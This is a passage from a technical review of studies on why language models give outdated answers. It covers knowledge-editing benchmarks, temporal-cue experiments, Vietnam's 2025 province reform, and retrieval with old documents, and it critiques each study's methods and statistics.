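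Among answers that matched any date, the outdated share fell because current answers increased by a larger proportion than outdated ones. Before rounding, the drop was about five percentage points for Llama's best version, four for Mistral trained on articles and six for Mistral trained on questions. But about two-thirds of these answers were still outdated. Without each model's answers to the same questions before and after training, we can't tell how many outdated answers the training replaced and how many it added.

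Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the learning. Llama scored similarly whether it was trained on articles or questions, but training on questions raised the probability of the correct answer's first token much more. The models also seemed to learn new information better about obscure people than about famous ones. This may be because an old answer is harder to replace when it appears more often in the original training data, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

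### Half a million edits

Keeping a model current by knowledge editing would take a very large number of edits. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* with WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and split into eight chronological batches. Each edit has a question in the update set, which tests whether the model learned the new answer, and one in the locality set, which asks about a similar subject and relation whose answer should stay the same. Before any updates, the five models, all with seven or eight billion parameters, got about 82% of the update questions wrong.

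ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred edits on Llama 2 7B. WISE, which stores edits in separate copies of some weights and chooses between them when it answers, avoided a collapse. But its accuracy declined steadily and returned to the level of the unedited model within 10,000 edits, less than half of the first batch.

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did better. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 edits, then its accuracy fell to or below its starting level, particularly on locality questions and questions that combine two facts. Thede and colleagues also tried averaging the newly trained LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch. This version learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 edits. It forgot little, and training on later batches sometimes improved its accuracy on earlier ones.

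The locality set is a good control because its questions closely resemble the edited ones. But the benchmark stores only the new answer, so it can't show whether a model still gives the old one. If a ROME model gets an update question wrong after 500 edits, it might be repeating the old fact or producing nonsense, and both score zero.

Many of these edits do not replace anything, either. The changes include facts that volunteers added to Wikidata. For example, one question asks who Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor was. Khayyám died in the 12th century, so an editor must have filled a gap or corrected an error. WikiBigEdit therefore mainly tests how many facts a method can add to a model without damaging it.

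### Wikipedia changes from the winter of 2025–26

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers updated Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with facts that changed between four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three updates used 500 changed facts for training. After each update, they scored the model on 50 other changed facts from the same period and on a fixed set of 50 stable facts.

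The stated reason for the stable set, that earlier benchmarks such as TemporalWiki cover only changed facts, is wrong. TemporalWiki has between 6,935 and 7,340 unchanged facts for each pair of months, over a hundred times as many as the new test.

Results differed sharply across the eight methods compared. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of replies that overlap enough with the reference answer.

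- GEPA, which leaves the weights alone and has a language model rewrite the system prompt, had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third. Its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.
- SDFT fine-tunes the model while holding it close to its previous version. Its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, although the method is meant to prevent forgetting.
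- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, gained 1.6 points on average over the three updates and did not lose accuracy on stable facts.

The researchers attribute GEPA's gains to the new facts it writes into the prompt, so the gains do not reflect a change in parametric knowledge. They also seem to have optimised the prompt on the same changed questions they used for scoring, which would inflate the result.

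With 50 questions, each question is worth two points. GRPO's average gain is therefore less than one question per update, and even its largest gain, 6.2 points, is about three questions. SDFT's 15-point drop is seven or eight questions, which is harder to dismiss but still comes from a very small set.

The scoring rule is also too lenient for dates. A reply counts as correct if its token F1 is at least 0.5, so "June 2022" passes when the reference is "June 2023". This means an outdated answer can count as an updated one, and the test does not store outdated answers separately. One published example of a changed fact gives Buenos Aires as the city twinned with São Paulo, but São Paulo has many twin cities, so this is probably an additive change.

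The researchers noticed some of these problems and ran a cleaner version of the experiment. They kept only types of fact that have a single answer, used a language model to discard edits that didn't change a fact, rewrote the questions, and reported token F1 directly instead of applying the 0.5 threshold. In this version, the trade-off between learning changed facts and keeping stable ones largely disappeared. SDFT no longer damaged stable facts, but it also didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and a related method, SDPO, reached about 0.22 on changed facts after the last update, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

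Ordinary fine-tuning also taught the model nothing measurable in the cleaner rerun, but it had little chance to, because each update was only about 16 training steps at a very low learning rate. The researchers kept the rate low because higher rates made the model collapse. They also changed the facts, the questions and the scoring all at once, so we can't tell from the rerun which of the three had caused the apparent forgetting.

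## Does an outdated answer mean the model never learned the new one?

In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, Llama 2 named Toshiba as the owner of the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020. Sharp had bought control of the company in 2018, and Llama 2's training data run to September 2022. The model may never have learned about the sale, or it may have learned about it and still given the older answer. Outdated accuracy can't distinguish these cases. A model that lacks the new fact needs newer training text or a document to read, while a model that has it may only need a better question.

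To find out whether a model that gives an outdated answer has learned the new one, researchers ask for the same fact in several ways. If the model gives the new answer to at least one wording, and could not have guessed it or copied it from the question, then it has learned the new answer.

### One fact in three formats

Nakshatri and colleagues ask about each changed fact in evolveQA in three formats. To find the facts, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the main subjects and topics from each announcement or outbreak report. A clustering program grouped similar topics, and Sonnet named the groups and split up incoherent ones. The program then clustered short passages about the same subject and topic to find details that recur across the documents, such as data transfer on Amazon's Snowball Edge storage devices. Finally, Sonnet wrote a question about each detail, extracted an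 answer from each relevant document, and combined the answers available before the tested model's cutoff.

Four of the researchers checked 100 of the questions. They found that 94% were about something that had changed, 80% passed every check on the question, and about 92% of the reference answers were correct. The sample probably makes the benchmark look better than it is, because half of it came from questions that a model had answered correctly. Models rarely answer a garbled question correctly, so such questions were less likely to be in the sample.

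In the open-ended format, the model gets only the question. In the multiple-choice format, it chooses between the current answer and wrong ones, including earlier answers where they exist. In the third format, it answers two yes/no questions, one stating the current fact and the other a false claim. The table shows the average results for the 12 models, in percent.

| | AWS | Azure | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
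| Changed facts, open-ended: current answer | 21 | 22 | 35 |
| Changed facts, open-ended: outdated answer | 48 | 43 | 36 |
| Changed facts, open-ended: other wrong answer | 31 | 35 | 29 |
| Changed facts, multiple choice: correct | 63 | 69 | 70 |
| Unchanged facts, open-ended: correct | 37 | 35 | 59 |
| Unchanged facts, multiple choice: correct | 74 | 70 | 81 |

Individual models gave the current answer to 12% to 51% of the open-ended questions and an outdated answer to 23% to 55%. On multiple choice, they scored 53% to 76%. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models know the newer answer but often fail to recall it without help.

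The jump in accuracy with multiple choice is weak evidence that a model had learned the new answer, because the format also raised accuracy on facts that hadn't changed. It added 22 to 38 points on unchanged facts and 35 to 47 on changed ones. Unchanged facts have no outdated answer for a model to give instead, so most of the gain must come from the format itself.

A more direct test is to take only the questions to which a model gave an outdated answer and check whether it picks the current answer in the multiple-choice version. Models reportedly did so 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for WHO. The paper's text does not give the number of options. With four, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a model that trusted its old answer would usually be wrong, since that answer is often one of the options. If models either knew the current answer or guessed among four, they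 would have known it in about 10% of the WHO cases and 27% of the AWS cases.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the totals, however. In the WHO set, being right on 32% of the outdated cases would supply only 12 of the 70 points scored on multiple choice. Even if the models also chose correctly on every question they had answered correctly before, about 24 points would remain. Those would have to come from the 29% of questions they had answered plainly wrong, so the models would have to choose correctly on more than 80% of the questions they seemed to know least about.

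The numbers fit much better if 32% is the share of all correct choices that followed an outdated open-ended answer. The models would then have picked the current answer in about 63% of the outdated cases for WHO, 59% for AWS and 65% for Azure. That would be considerably stronger evidence that they had learned the newer facts.

Even then, a model may pick the right option without having learned the fact. In one published example, the correct option says an Amazon service keeps 90 days of data, and the false one says 14 days. Limits and region counts at cloud companies mostly grow, so choosing the largest number would often give the right answer. The right option may also be more detailed, because Sonnet assembled it from several documents. Giving the same options to a model whose training ended before the change would show how often such guesses succeed.

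The yes/no test gives a model credit only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, so a model can't pass by agreeing with everything. Random answers would pass 25% of the time, and models passed on 33% to 68% of the changed facts. Google's small Gemma 3 4B accepted about 81% of the true statements about unchanged facts but also 63% of the false ones, so a test with only true statements would have overstated its knowledge.

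Nakshatri and colleagues also added hints to the open-ended questions. Naming the subject, topic and detail being asked about raised accuracy by up to 11 points, so some of the failures probably come from questions that are unclear about which detail is wanted. Adding a date, chosen relative to the model's cutoff, raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on average for AWS, but that average includes many facts the model never learned, which a date can't help it recall.

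### Comparing the two names directly

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, gave a name to the case in which a model has learned the new fact but prefers the old one: parametric temporal conflict. Let $q$ be a question without a date and $c$ a temporal cue, such as "As of 2024". A model has a conflict about a fact if

$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c).$$

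The old answer is more probable without a date, and the new one is much more probable with it.

The dataset contains 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. Each had to be a clean handover with no vacancy, and the earlier holder had to have served a minimum term. The tests used four base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Because names differ in length, the tests compared them by average log-probability per token.

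A record counted only if the new name, given the date, averaged at least −3 on this scale, which is a probability of about 5% per token. The filter is meant to remove facts that the model never learned, but it can let some through. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.0001 and each of the others 0.9, because the rest of a rare surname is easy to predict from its beginning. The average is about −2.4, so the name passes even though the model would almost never write it.

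Without a date, the old name outscored the new one in 53% to 54% of all records. That is close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference, and similar to the forced-choice results in EvolvingQA. Among records that passed the filter, 4.1% to 10.3% showed a conflict. Llama 3.1 8B had 596 conflicts among the roughly 4,700 records where the old name scored higher, or about 13%, compared with about 2% for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the other records where the old name scored higher, the test found no sign that the model could produce the new name, but this doesn't prove that the model never learned it.

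For the conflicts, a date prefix such as "In 2024:" made the new name more probable than the old one in 61% to 81% of cases. Conflicts are by definition cases where a date reverses the model's preference, so this mostly shows that the reversal carries over to another wording. A better control, changing the model's internal activations in a random direction, flipped 18% to 31% of the answers. So in many cases the two names were close enough in probability for noise to reverse their order, but the date prefix reversed far more. On facts without a conflict, the prefix left 93% to 98% of answers unchanged. An instruction to answer with the current fact was much less effective and flipped 15% to 42%.

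Hossain and colleagues also ran each question with and without a date, then copied the model's internal state at the last word of the dated version into the undated one. Copying the state from a single late layer flipped the model's preference in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. So by those layers, the model has computed something from the date that is enough to change its preference.

The evidence covers only comparisons between two names the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and no method reliably got them to name the new holder. A classifier trained to detect conflicts from the model's internal state also scored close to chance (0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance). Elbadry and colleagues' probe did much better, but it predicts whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model usually can't have learned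 those changes.

### A reform that changed thousands of addresses

Testing chat models is a better way to measure what people will read. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 chat models about Vietnam's 2025 reform, which cut 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Because one event changed thousands of related facts, a tester can check whether a model that has learned the main fact also knows its consequences.

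Phan and Nguyen checked the official table that matches old communes and wards to new ones (they call both "wards") against a mapping that a separate project had built from other government texts. The two sources agreed on 10,564 of the 10,565 pairs in the official table, and Phan and Nguyen settled the disagreements by reading the legal resolutions. The 7,995 test items ask, among other things, for a ward's current province, its new name or its updated address.

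Without any documents, seven small models that didn't know about the reform correctly answered 73% to 91% of the questions where neither the province nor the ward had changed, but at most 1% of those where both had. When both had changed, 88% to 95% of their answers were from before the reform. The high scores on unchanged items show that the models understood the task, which rules out confusion about the format as the reason for the old answers. But a model can get those items right by repeating the name in the question, so the scores don't show that it knows the geography.

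Models that had learned about the reform sometimes reported changes that hadn't happened. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B correctly answered only 40% of the questions where nothing had changed. When asked which ward an unchanged ward had become, it named a different one 80% of the time.

### Which models know the reform?

Before scoring the main experiment, Phan and Nguyen wrote down a test for whether a model knows about the 2025 reform. They took 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. A typical question asks which province Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, belongs to. The answer was Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu until the reform and is now Ho Chi Minh City. They prefixed each question with "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units", and a model passed if it named only the new province in at least half of its answers.

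Twenty of the 67 models passed. The true number may be higher, because three models returned too many empty answers to be judged. Of the 26 models that ran on the researchers' own machines, only Muse-Glimmer passed.

The same 20 models then answered the questions without the prefix. Fourteen of them named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. One of these, GPT-5.5, named only the old province every time, although the service the researchers used to access it supplied the current date. Of the other six, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer, whose fixed prompt includes the current date, named only the new province about half the time.

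Adding a prefix such as "As of [month and year]", with a date after the reform, recovered much of the missing knowledge. Six models then gave only the new province every time. For most of the 20 models, the date worked about as well as naming the reform, but four weaker models needed the question to name the reform. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20% with the date and 78% with the reform named, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45% and 68%.

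With only a plain question, most of these models would therefore have seemed not to have learned of a change that they could describe when asked differently. But a model can learn about the reform without learning all its details. Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Muse-Glimmer gave the correct new province for 68% to 84% of the wards in the main test, but the correct new name for at most 4% of renamed wards. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the renamed wards, with 65%. When a model gives an old ward name, the new one may well be missing from its weights.

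### When a cue invites a guess

Naming the reform in the question reveals that provinces changed, so a model that never learned about the reform can infer that the old province probably joined a neighbour and guess a likely one. MiniMax-M3 failed the knowledge test, yet its accuracy rose from 0% without a cue to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. Two of Xiaomi's MiMo models rose to about 20% with the same cue. When the question gave only a date, these three models scored between 1% and 8%.

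The date cue is better evidence of knowledge because it doesn't reveal that anything happened. The 50% threshold is not far above what guessing can achieve, so a score just over it is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

Even a date can make a model change an answer that is still correct. Phan and Nguyen included wards whose province kept its name in the reform, so the right answer did not change. With either cue, accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points for Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, because both models assigned wards to neighbouring provinces. Accuracy on these wards changed by no more than 3 points for DeepSeek, GPT-6 and the larger Claude models. A tester who used only wards whose province name had changed would see a large improvement from the cue and miss the new errors.

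### Answers that name both provinces

Phan and Nguyen's main score, strict accuracy, counts only replies that name the new province alone. They also counted old-only answers, which name just the old province and give a reader no hint that anything has changed. The table shows, in percent, how three models answered the plain questions.

| Model | New province only | Both, new one first | Both, old one first | Old province only |
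|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 13 | 30 | At most 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 14 | 70 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Fable 5.1 scores two points higher than GPT-5.5 on strict accuracy. Of the 14 models that rarely gave the new province alone, it was the least likely to give only the old one, since it mentioned the new province in 86% of its replies.

Outside the Claude family, answers that name both are rare, so the choice of rule mainly affects how Claude models compare with others. It also changes how large the effect of a date appears. With an "as of" date, Claude Opus 4.8's old-only answers fell from 92% to 10%, but only 14% of its answers gave just the new province, because most named both.

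Results also vary between runs. The researchers ran the 80 questions three times on four models. Sonnet 5.5, which gave the new province alone about half of the time, got the same label in all three runs on only 56% of the questions, and overall rates moved by up to 10 points. The 80 wards also come from only 24 old provinces. A model that has learned one merger can answer for several wards, so the test has fewer than 80 independent questions.

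### Where the date appears

A chat service usually gives the date in the system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this works as well as putting the date in the question. They used 80 questions that left out the old province, so a model had to recall it instead of copying it. They ran these experiments after seeing the main results, so the findings are more exploratory. The models in the table had reasoning switched off, so they answered without first writing out intermediate steps.

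| How the model got the date | Old-only answers |
|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% |
| "Today is [date]" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; Opus 4.7 31%, Sonnet 5.5 19% |
| "As of [date]" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; Sonnet 5.5 1% |
| From a date tool's result or an earlier turn in the conversation | 69–99% |

Putting a date in the question worked better than putting today's date in the system prompt for every model tested with both, although the difference for Tencent's HY4 was small enough to be chance. A date in the question lowered GPT-6's old-only answers by 74 points. The benefit comes partly from position and partly from wording. Moving the same "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of the eight models, while an "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made one worse.

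Offering the models a tool that returns today's date did not solve the problem. Five of the six never used it unless instructed to. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called the tool on 29% of the questions and still answered with the old province every time.

With reasoning switched on, seven of eight models gave no old-only answers when the question included an "as of" date. This helps explain why the date seemed more effective in the main experiment, where several models reasoned even though the researchers had asked the service to turn reasoning off. Putting today's date in the system prompt was less reliable even with reasoning, as GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave 70% to 78% old-only answers. Testers should therefore measure whether a model reasoned, because the setting isn't always followed.

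### Why the old answer comes out first

Some old answers may come from a literal reading of the question. Xuyên Mộc district no longer exists, so a question that mentions it can sound like a question about the old map, where Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is the correct province. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards by their new names, with no district. For names that had also existed before the reform, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers and hardly ever gave the old one alone. When the question named an old ward and district but no province, the same models gave only the old province 85% to 96% of the time. The literal reading is therefore a good explanation for these two models.

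A literal reading doesn't explain the other results. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of those names, Haiku 5.5 for 49%, and Muse-Glimmer without its built-in date for 57%. It also can't explain the results of Hossain and colleagues, whose questions ask who holds an office now and mention nothing obsolete.

Another possibility is that a model doesn't know today's date, or doesn't use it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as the present by asking it directly and by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2019 there" with "was" or with "is" or "will". Across 13 base models, the year at which the past tense stopped being favored was on average 10 months from the end of the training data. Putting a date in the system prompt changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of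 trials, but changed the year implied by their choice of tense in only 1.7%.

So a model can repeat the date it was given while its choice of words still follows the date implied by its training. This only loosely resembles the weak effect of the system prompt on Vietnamese addresses. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tense, and they got no clear result when they tried to recover the current year from what the models knew about the world.

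A missing date is also not enough to explain the old answers. A model that has learned about the reform must have training text from around mid-2025 or later, so even if it answered as of the end of its training, the new province would usually be correct. For Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, adding the word "currently" worked as well as giving a date. Between 92% and 100% of their answers then put the new province first, so these models needed only a cue that the question was about the present. Muse-Glimmer does seem to depend on the date. Its old-only answers rose to 89% when the researchers removed the date from its fixed prompt, and to 99% when they gave it a date before the reform.

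The amount of old text in training probably matters most, although the evidence is indirect. Decades of documents place Hòa Hiệp in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu or an earlier province, and only documents written since mid-2025 place it in Ho Chi Minh City. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest didn't know about the reform. The nine later ones did, but only the recent Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered with only the new province more than 10% of the time without a cue. That fits the accumulation of text about the new map, though Anthropic may also have changed how its models treat questions about the present.

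Hossain and colleagues also found a pattern that fits this explanation. In their three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. After an earlier change, text with the new name has had time to catch up with the older text, and after a very late one, there may be too little of it for the model to learn the new name at all. Mistral and Llama had 193 conflicts in common and the two Qwen models only 38, which Hossain and colleagues took as a sign that training dates matter more than shared design. But Mistral and Llama had many more conflicts overall. The overlap is about 40% of the smaller set in both pairs, so it is weak evidence about either cause.

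The amount of old text in the training data can explain why a model gives the old answer by default, even if adding a date to the question changes that answer. News about the reform contains many dates from 2025, so an "as of" date in the question may call up that text more directly than a date in the system prompt does. Neither group of researchers tested this by counting the old and new names in the training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues did a similar count for OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, and found that how often each year appeared with each verb tense closely matched the model's choices. Counting the names of former and current office-holders in the same way would show how much more often a new name has to appear before a model gives it in answer to a question with no date.

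## Does looking the answer up remove outdated answers?

In retrieval, a search program adds passages to the prompt, so a model trained years ago can give today's answer if the passages are current.

Kim and colleagues tested retrieval on EvolvingQA with DPR, which turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the closest matches. On the March questions, a T5 model reading the retrieved text gave the updated answer 23.87% of the time and the outdated answer 4.23%, compared with 2.41% and 2.30% for the starting model without any text. Retrieval gave about ten times as many updated answers, far more than any of the training methods did.

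Outdated accuracy also rose, because the model with text gave more answers that matched one of the two stored answers. The outdated share is more informative here. It fell from 49% to 15%, and was between 12% and 21% in the later months. Those later scores are rough, because from April on every retrieval score for new facts and updated answers is a multiple of a third of a point, as it would be with a sample of 300 questions. A sample of that size would give a margin of error of up to five points.

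The test was also easy. Its questions often repeat the wording of the passage that answers them, whereas real users don't know how the source phrased the fact. The model also only has to find one name or number in the text. Kim and colleagues give the test's easiness as a reason not to conclude that retrieval can replace further training.

Shared wording helps a search program find the right article, but not the right version. The question "What is Azerbaijan's rank on the Human Development Index?" matches the sentence with "88th" and the sentence with "91st" equally well. If the collection contains both, the old one is about as likely to come up as the new one.

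### Old facts in current articles

EvoWiki shows that outdated answers can return even when the articles are up to date. Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the 15 best-matching passages from a collection of about 15,000 Wikipedia articles. They tried both BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares vectors as DPR does, as retrievers. The table shows the results, in percent, on evolved facts that need only one step. The outdated column is again the looser score minus the score for current answers.

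| Text in the prompt | Current answer | Current or outdated | Outdated answer | Outdated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 72 |
| Passages found by BM25 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 17.7 | 33 |
| Passages found by Contriever | 49.0 | 72.7 | 23.7 | 33 |
| The one sentence with the answer | 75.2 | 83.5 | 8.2 | 10 |

With Contriever, the model gave outdated answers more often than it did with no text. It was right on 72.7% of uncharted facts, which had no earlier answer. On evolved facts, its current and outdated answers together also made up 72.7%. So the model seems to have found an answer about equally often in both cases, but a third of the answers it found for evolved facts were outdated.

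The articles probably supplied many of the outdated answers, since a search for a former footballer's occupation can return paragraphs about both his football career and his driving school. When the model got only the sentence with the current answer, outdated answers fell to 8.2%. Most of the remaining ones presumably came from the model's weights, although a sentence can mention the old job as well as the new one.

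Training the model on the articles first made this slightly worse. When given the right sentence, it then gave the current answer 71.0% of the time and the outdated one 12.4%. This fits the earlier finding that training on current articles also strengthens old facts.

In ViAdminShift, Phan and Nguyen put an old and a new passage about the same place into the prompt. Where Vietnamese Wikipedia had an article, they used its versions from before and after the 2025 reform. For other places, they used the official tables to generate passages marked with dates. On 1,262 questions, small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, while five models that had learned about it did so 0% to 5% of the time. Without passages, the same kind of model as the first group gave the old answer far more often, to about nine in ten questions about places that had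 changed.

Knowing the new fact may protect a model from an old passage, but this comparison can't establish that. Four of the five are commercial models available only through their developers' services, and they are probably better at reading comprehension in general. Phan and Nguyen note that the two groups also differ in size or provider. A fairer test would use one model and compare its answers about changes it had learned with its answers about changes it hadn't.

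### A search collection that keeps old versions

Ouyang and colleagues designed HoH to measure how outdated documents affect a system that searches for answers. HoH's search collection contains the current and earlier versions of every Wikipedia article its questions are based on. A language model grades each reply as perfect (1 point), missing (0 points) if the system says it is unsure, or harmful (−1 point) if the answer is wrong. The overall score is the share of perfect replies minus the share of harmful ones.

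Unlike updated accuracy, this score distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. The harmful class includes both outdated and invented answers, so only a comparison between conditions shows the effect of old text.

Ordinary word-matching search put a current document in its top five results for 87.1% of 10,000 questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Lowering the ranking of older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated result to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%. Vector-based retrievers had a similar problem. The best one found a current passage for 77.5% of the questions and an outdated passage for 56.8%.

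With this search engine, the overall scores were 51.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 40.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Models did well when the search returned only current passages. They did worse when it also returned old ones, and gave many wrong answers when it returned only old ones. When it returned neither, they more often answered "I don't know". These four groups contain different questions, though, and a question whose current passage is easy to find may also be easy to answer.

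A more controlled experiment fixed the passages in advance. The table compares prompts with four passages each that differ only in whether an outdated passage replaces one of the unrelated ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Passages | Perfect | Missing | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Current, three unrelated | 92.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| | Current, outdated, two unrelated | 80.8 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
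| Llama 3.1 8B | Current, three unrelated | 88.4 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| | Current, outdated, two unrelated | 68.5 | 12.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Current, three unrelated | 76.2 | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| | Current, outdated, two unrelated | 53.7 | 26.4 | 19.9 |

One outdated passage raised the rate of wrong answers by 10 to 16 percentage points, even though the prompt included the current date, each document's last-modified date and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

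The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With two unrelated passages, Llama 3.1 70B gave 9.4% harmful answers when the newest passage came first and 20.1% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B gave 35.9% and 13.4%, respectively. In the worst case, with the newest passage first and five unrelated ones, Qwen's score was −2.77 because it gave more wrong answers than right ones. A tester who used only one order could find either model better at coping with old text, depending on the order chosen.

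Ouyang and colleagues point out that their old documents are earlier versions of the same articles and so look nearly identical to the current ones. On the web, an outdated page may come from another site and be written differently, which could make it easier to spot, or harder if it looks more authoritative.

### When an old document replaces a correct answer

An old document can also mislead a model that already had the right answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tests this with 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to government agencies' readings of unclear laws.

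If $E_m$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly with no document, the poisoning rate is the share of these that it no longer answers correctly after reading an outdated one:

$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer with old document} \neq \text{current answer}\right].$$

The old document gives a recommendation under a dated heading, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2019". With that neutral heading and no further instruction, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%.

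The paper's widest range, 17% to 91% across four models and four subjects, comes from prompts with this instruction. Those prompts also describe the old document as the "most current" one, so these figures reflect models following the prompt's false description at least as much as failing to notice that the document is old. The 30% and 37% are better estimates of the effect of an old document alone, although each is based on only about 50 questions.

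Some of the lost answers might have changed anyway. To check, the researchers replaced the old document with a matching current one for the 87 medical questions. None of the correct answers became wrong, so the mere presence of a document doesn't explain the losses. The current document also corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong without text. Models followed the current document almost every time and the old one often, which suggests that they relied heavily on whatever text they got.

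Would dates help a model tell the difference? For 50 reversals, the researchers kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. One date fell while the guidance was still valid and the other after its replacement. The gap between the two is

$$G_m = (\text{old-answer rate while valid}) - (\text{old-answer rate after replacement}),$$

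which is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for one that ignores the date.

| Model | Dates only | A sentence stating when the guidance stopped applying |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The large models could apply an expiry date almost perfectly when given one. Publication dates alone helped little, but that isn't clearly a reasoning failure. A document from 2019 may still be correct in 2026, and a model can't tell that it is outdated without having learned of the change or seen a newer document. For collections of guidance or law, the practical lesson is to store the date a rule stopped applying as well as its publication date.

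Filtering documents before the model reads them helped less. The researchers gave a ranking program one current and two outdated documents per question and had it favour recent ones. With accurate dates, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points. When dates were missing, the gain was small, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

### Failures after the search has succeeded

A system that searches the web can answer wrongly because of a bad query, poor search results or a misreading of good ones. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separated these causes for 144 questions about fast-changing facts. For each failure, their program checked whether the search results contained the evidence needed, then reran the model with only that evidence. If the model succeeded, the program ran it once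 more with the other retrieved pages added back, and counted it as distracted if it then failed.

GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with its own search tool and 48.6% without searching. With three other search tools, it scored 36.1% to 43.1%, which is worse than not searching.

GPT-5.4 still went wrong when it had the right evidence in 88.9% of its reviewed failures, and 27.8% involved a problem with the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. A failure can have both causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These percentages and the reported significance tests are consistent with only 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. One rerun per condition is also a weak basis for calling a model distracted, because some answers change from run to run.

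Some of the models' answers were marked wrong because of errors in the benchmark's reference answers. The researchers found that 76% of these errors arose because the true answer had changed since the reference was written.

Hu and colleagues also question whether old documents are the main problem. They examined HoH and a second benchmark and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. A model could therefore do well by always trusting the newest document, without understanding why the others no longer apply. Their own benchmark adds harder material to the same 144 questions:

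| Pages added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages only | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a similar but different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented facts | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 6.3 points, or nine questions. Newer pages about a slightly different question lowered it more. For example, a page might give a record for the United States when the user asked about the whole world. The newest-document rule picks the wrong page in these cases.

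The loss from old pages is much smaller than in HoH, where a single outdated passage lowered the share of perfect answers by 12 to 23 points. The models probably explain part of the difference, since Hu and colleagues tested 2026 models that reason at length before answering, while HoH tested 2024 models that answered directly. HoH's outdated passage is also almost a copy of the current one, unlike the old pages that Hu and colleagues used. GPT-5.4-mini missed 29% of Hu and colleagues' questions even with perfect evidence, so old pages had fewer correct answers that they could turn wrong.

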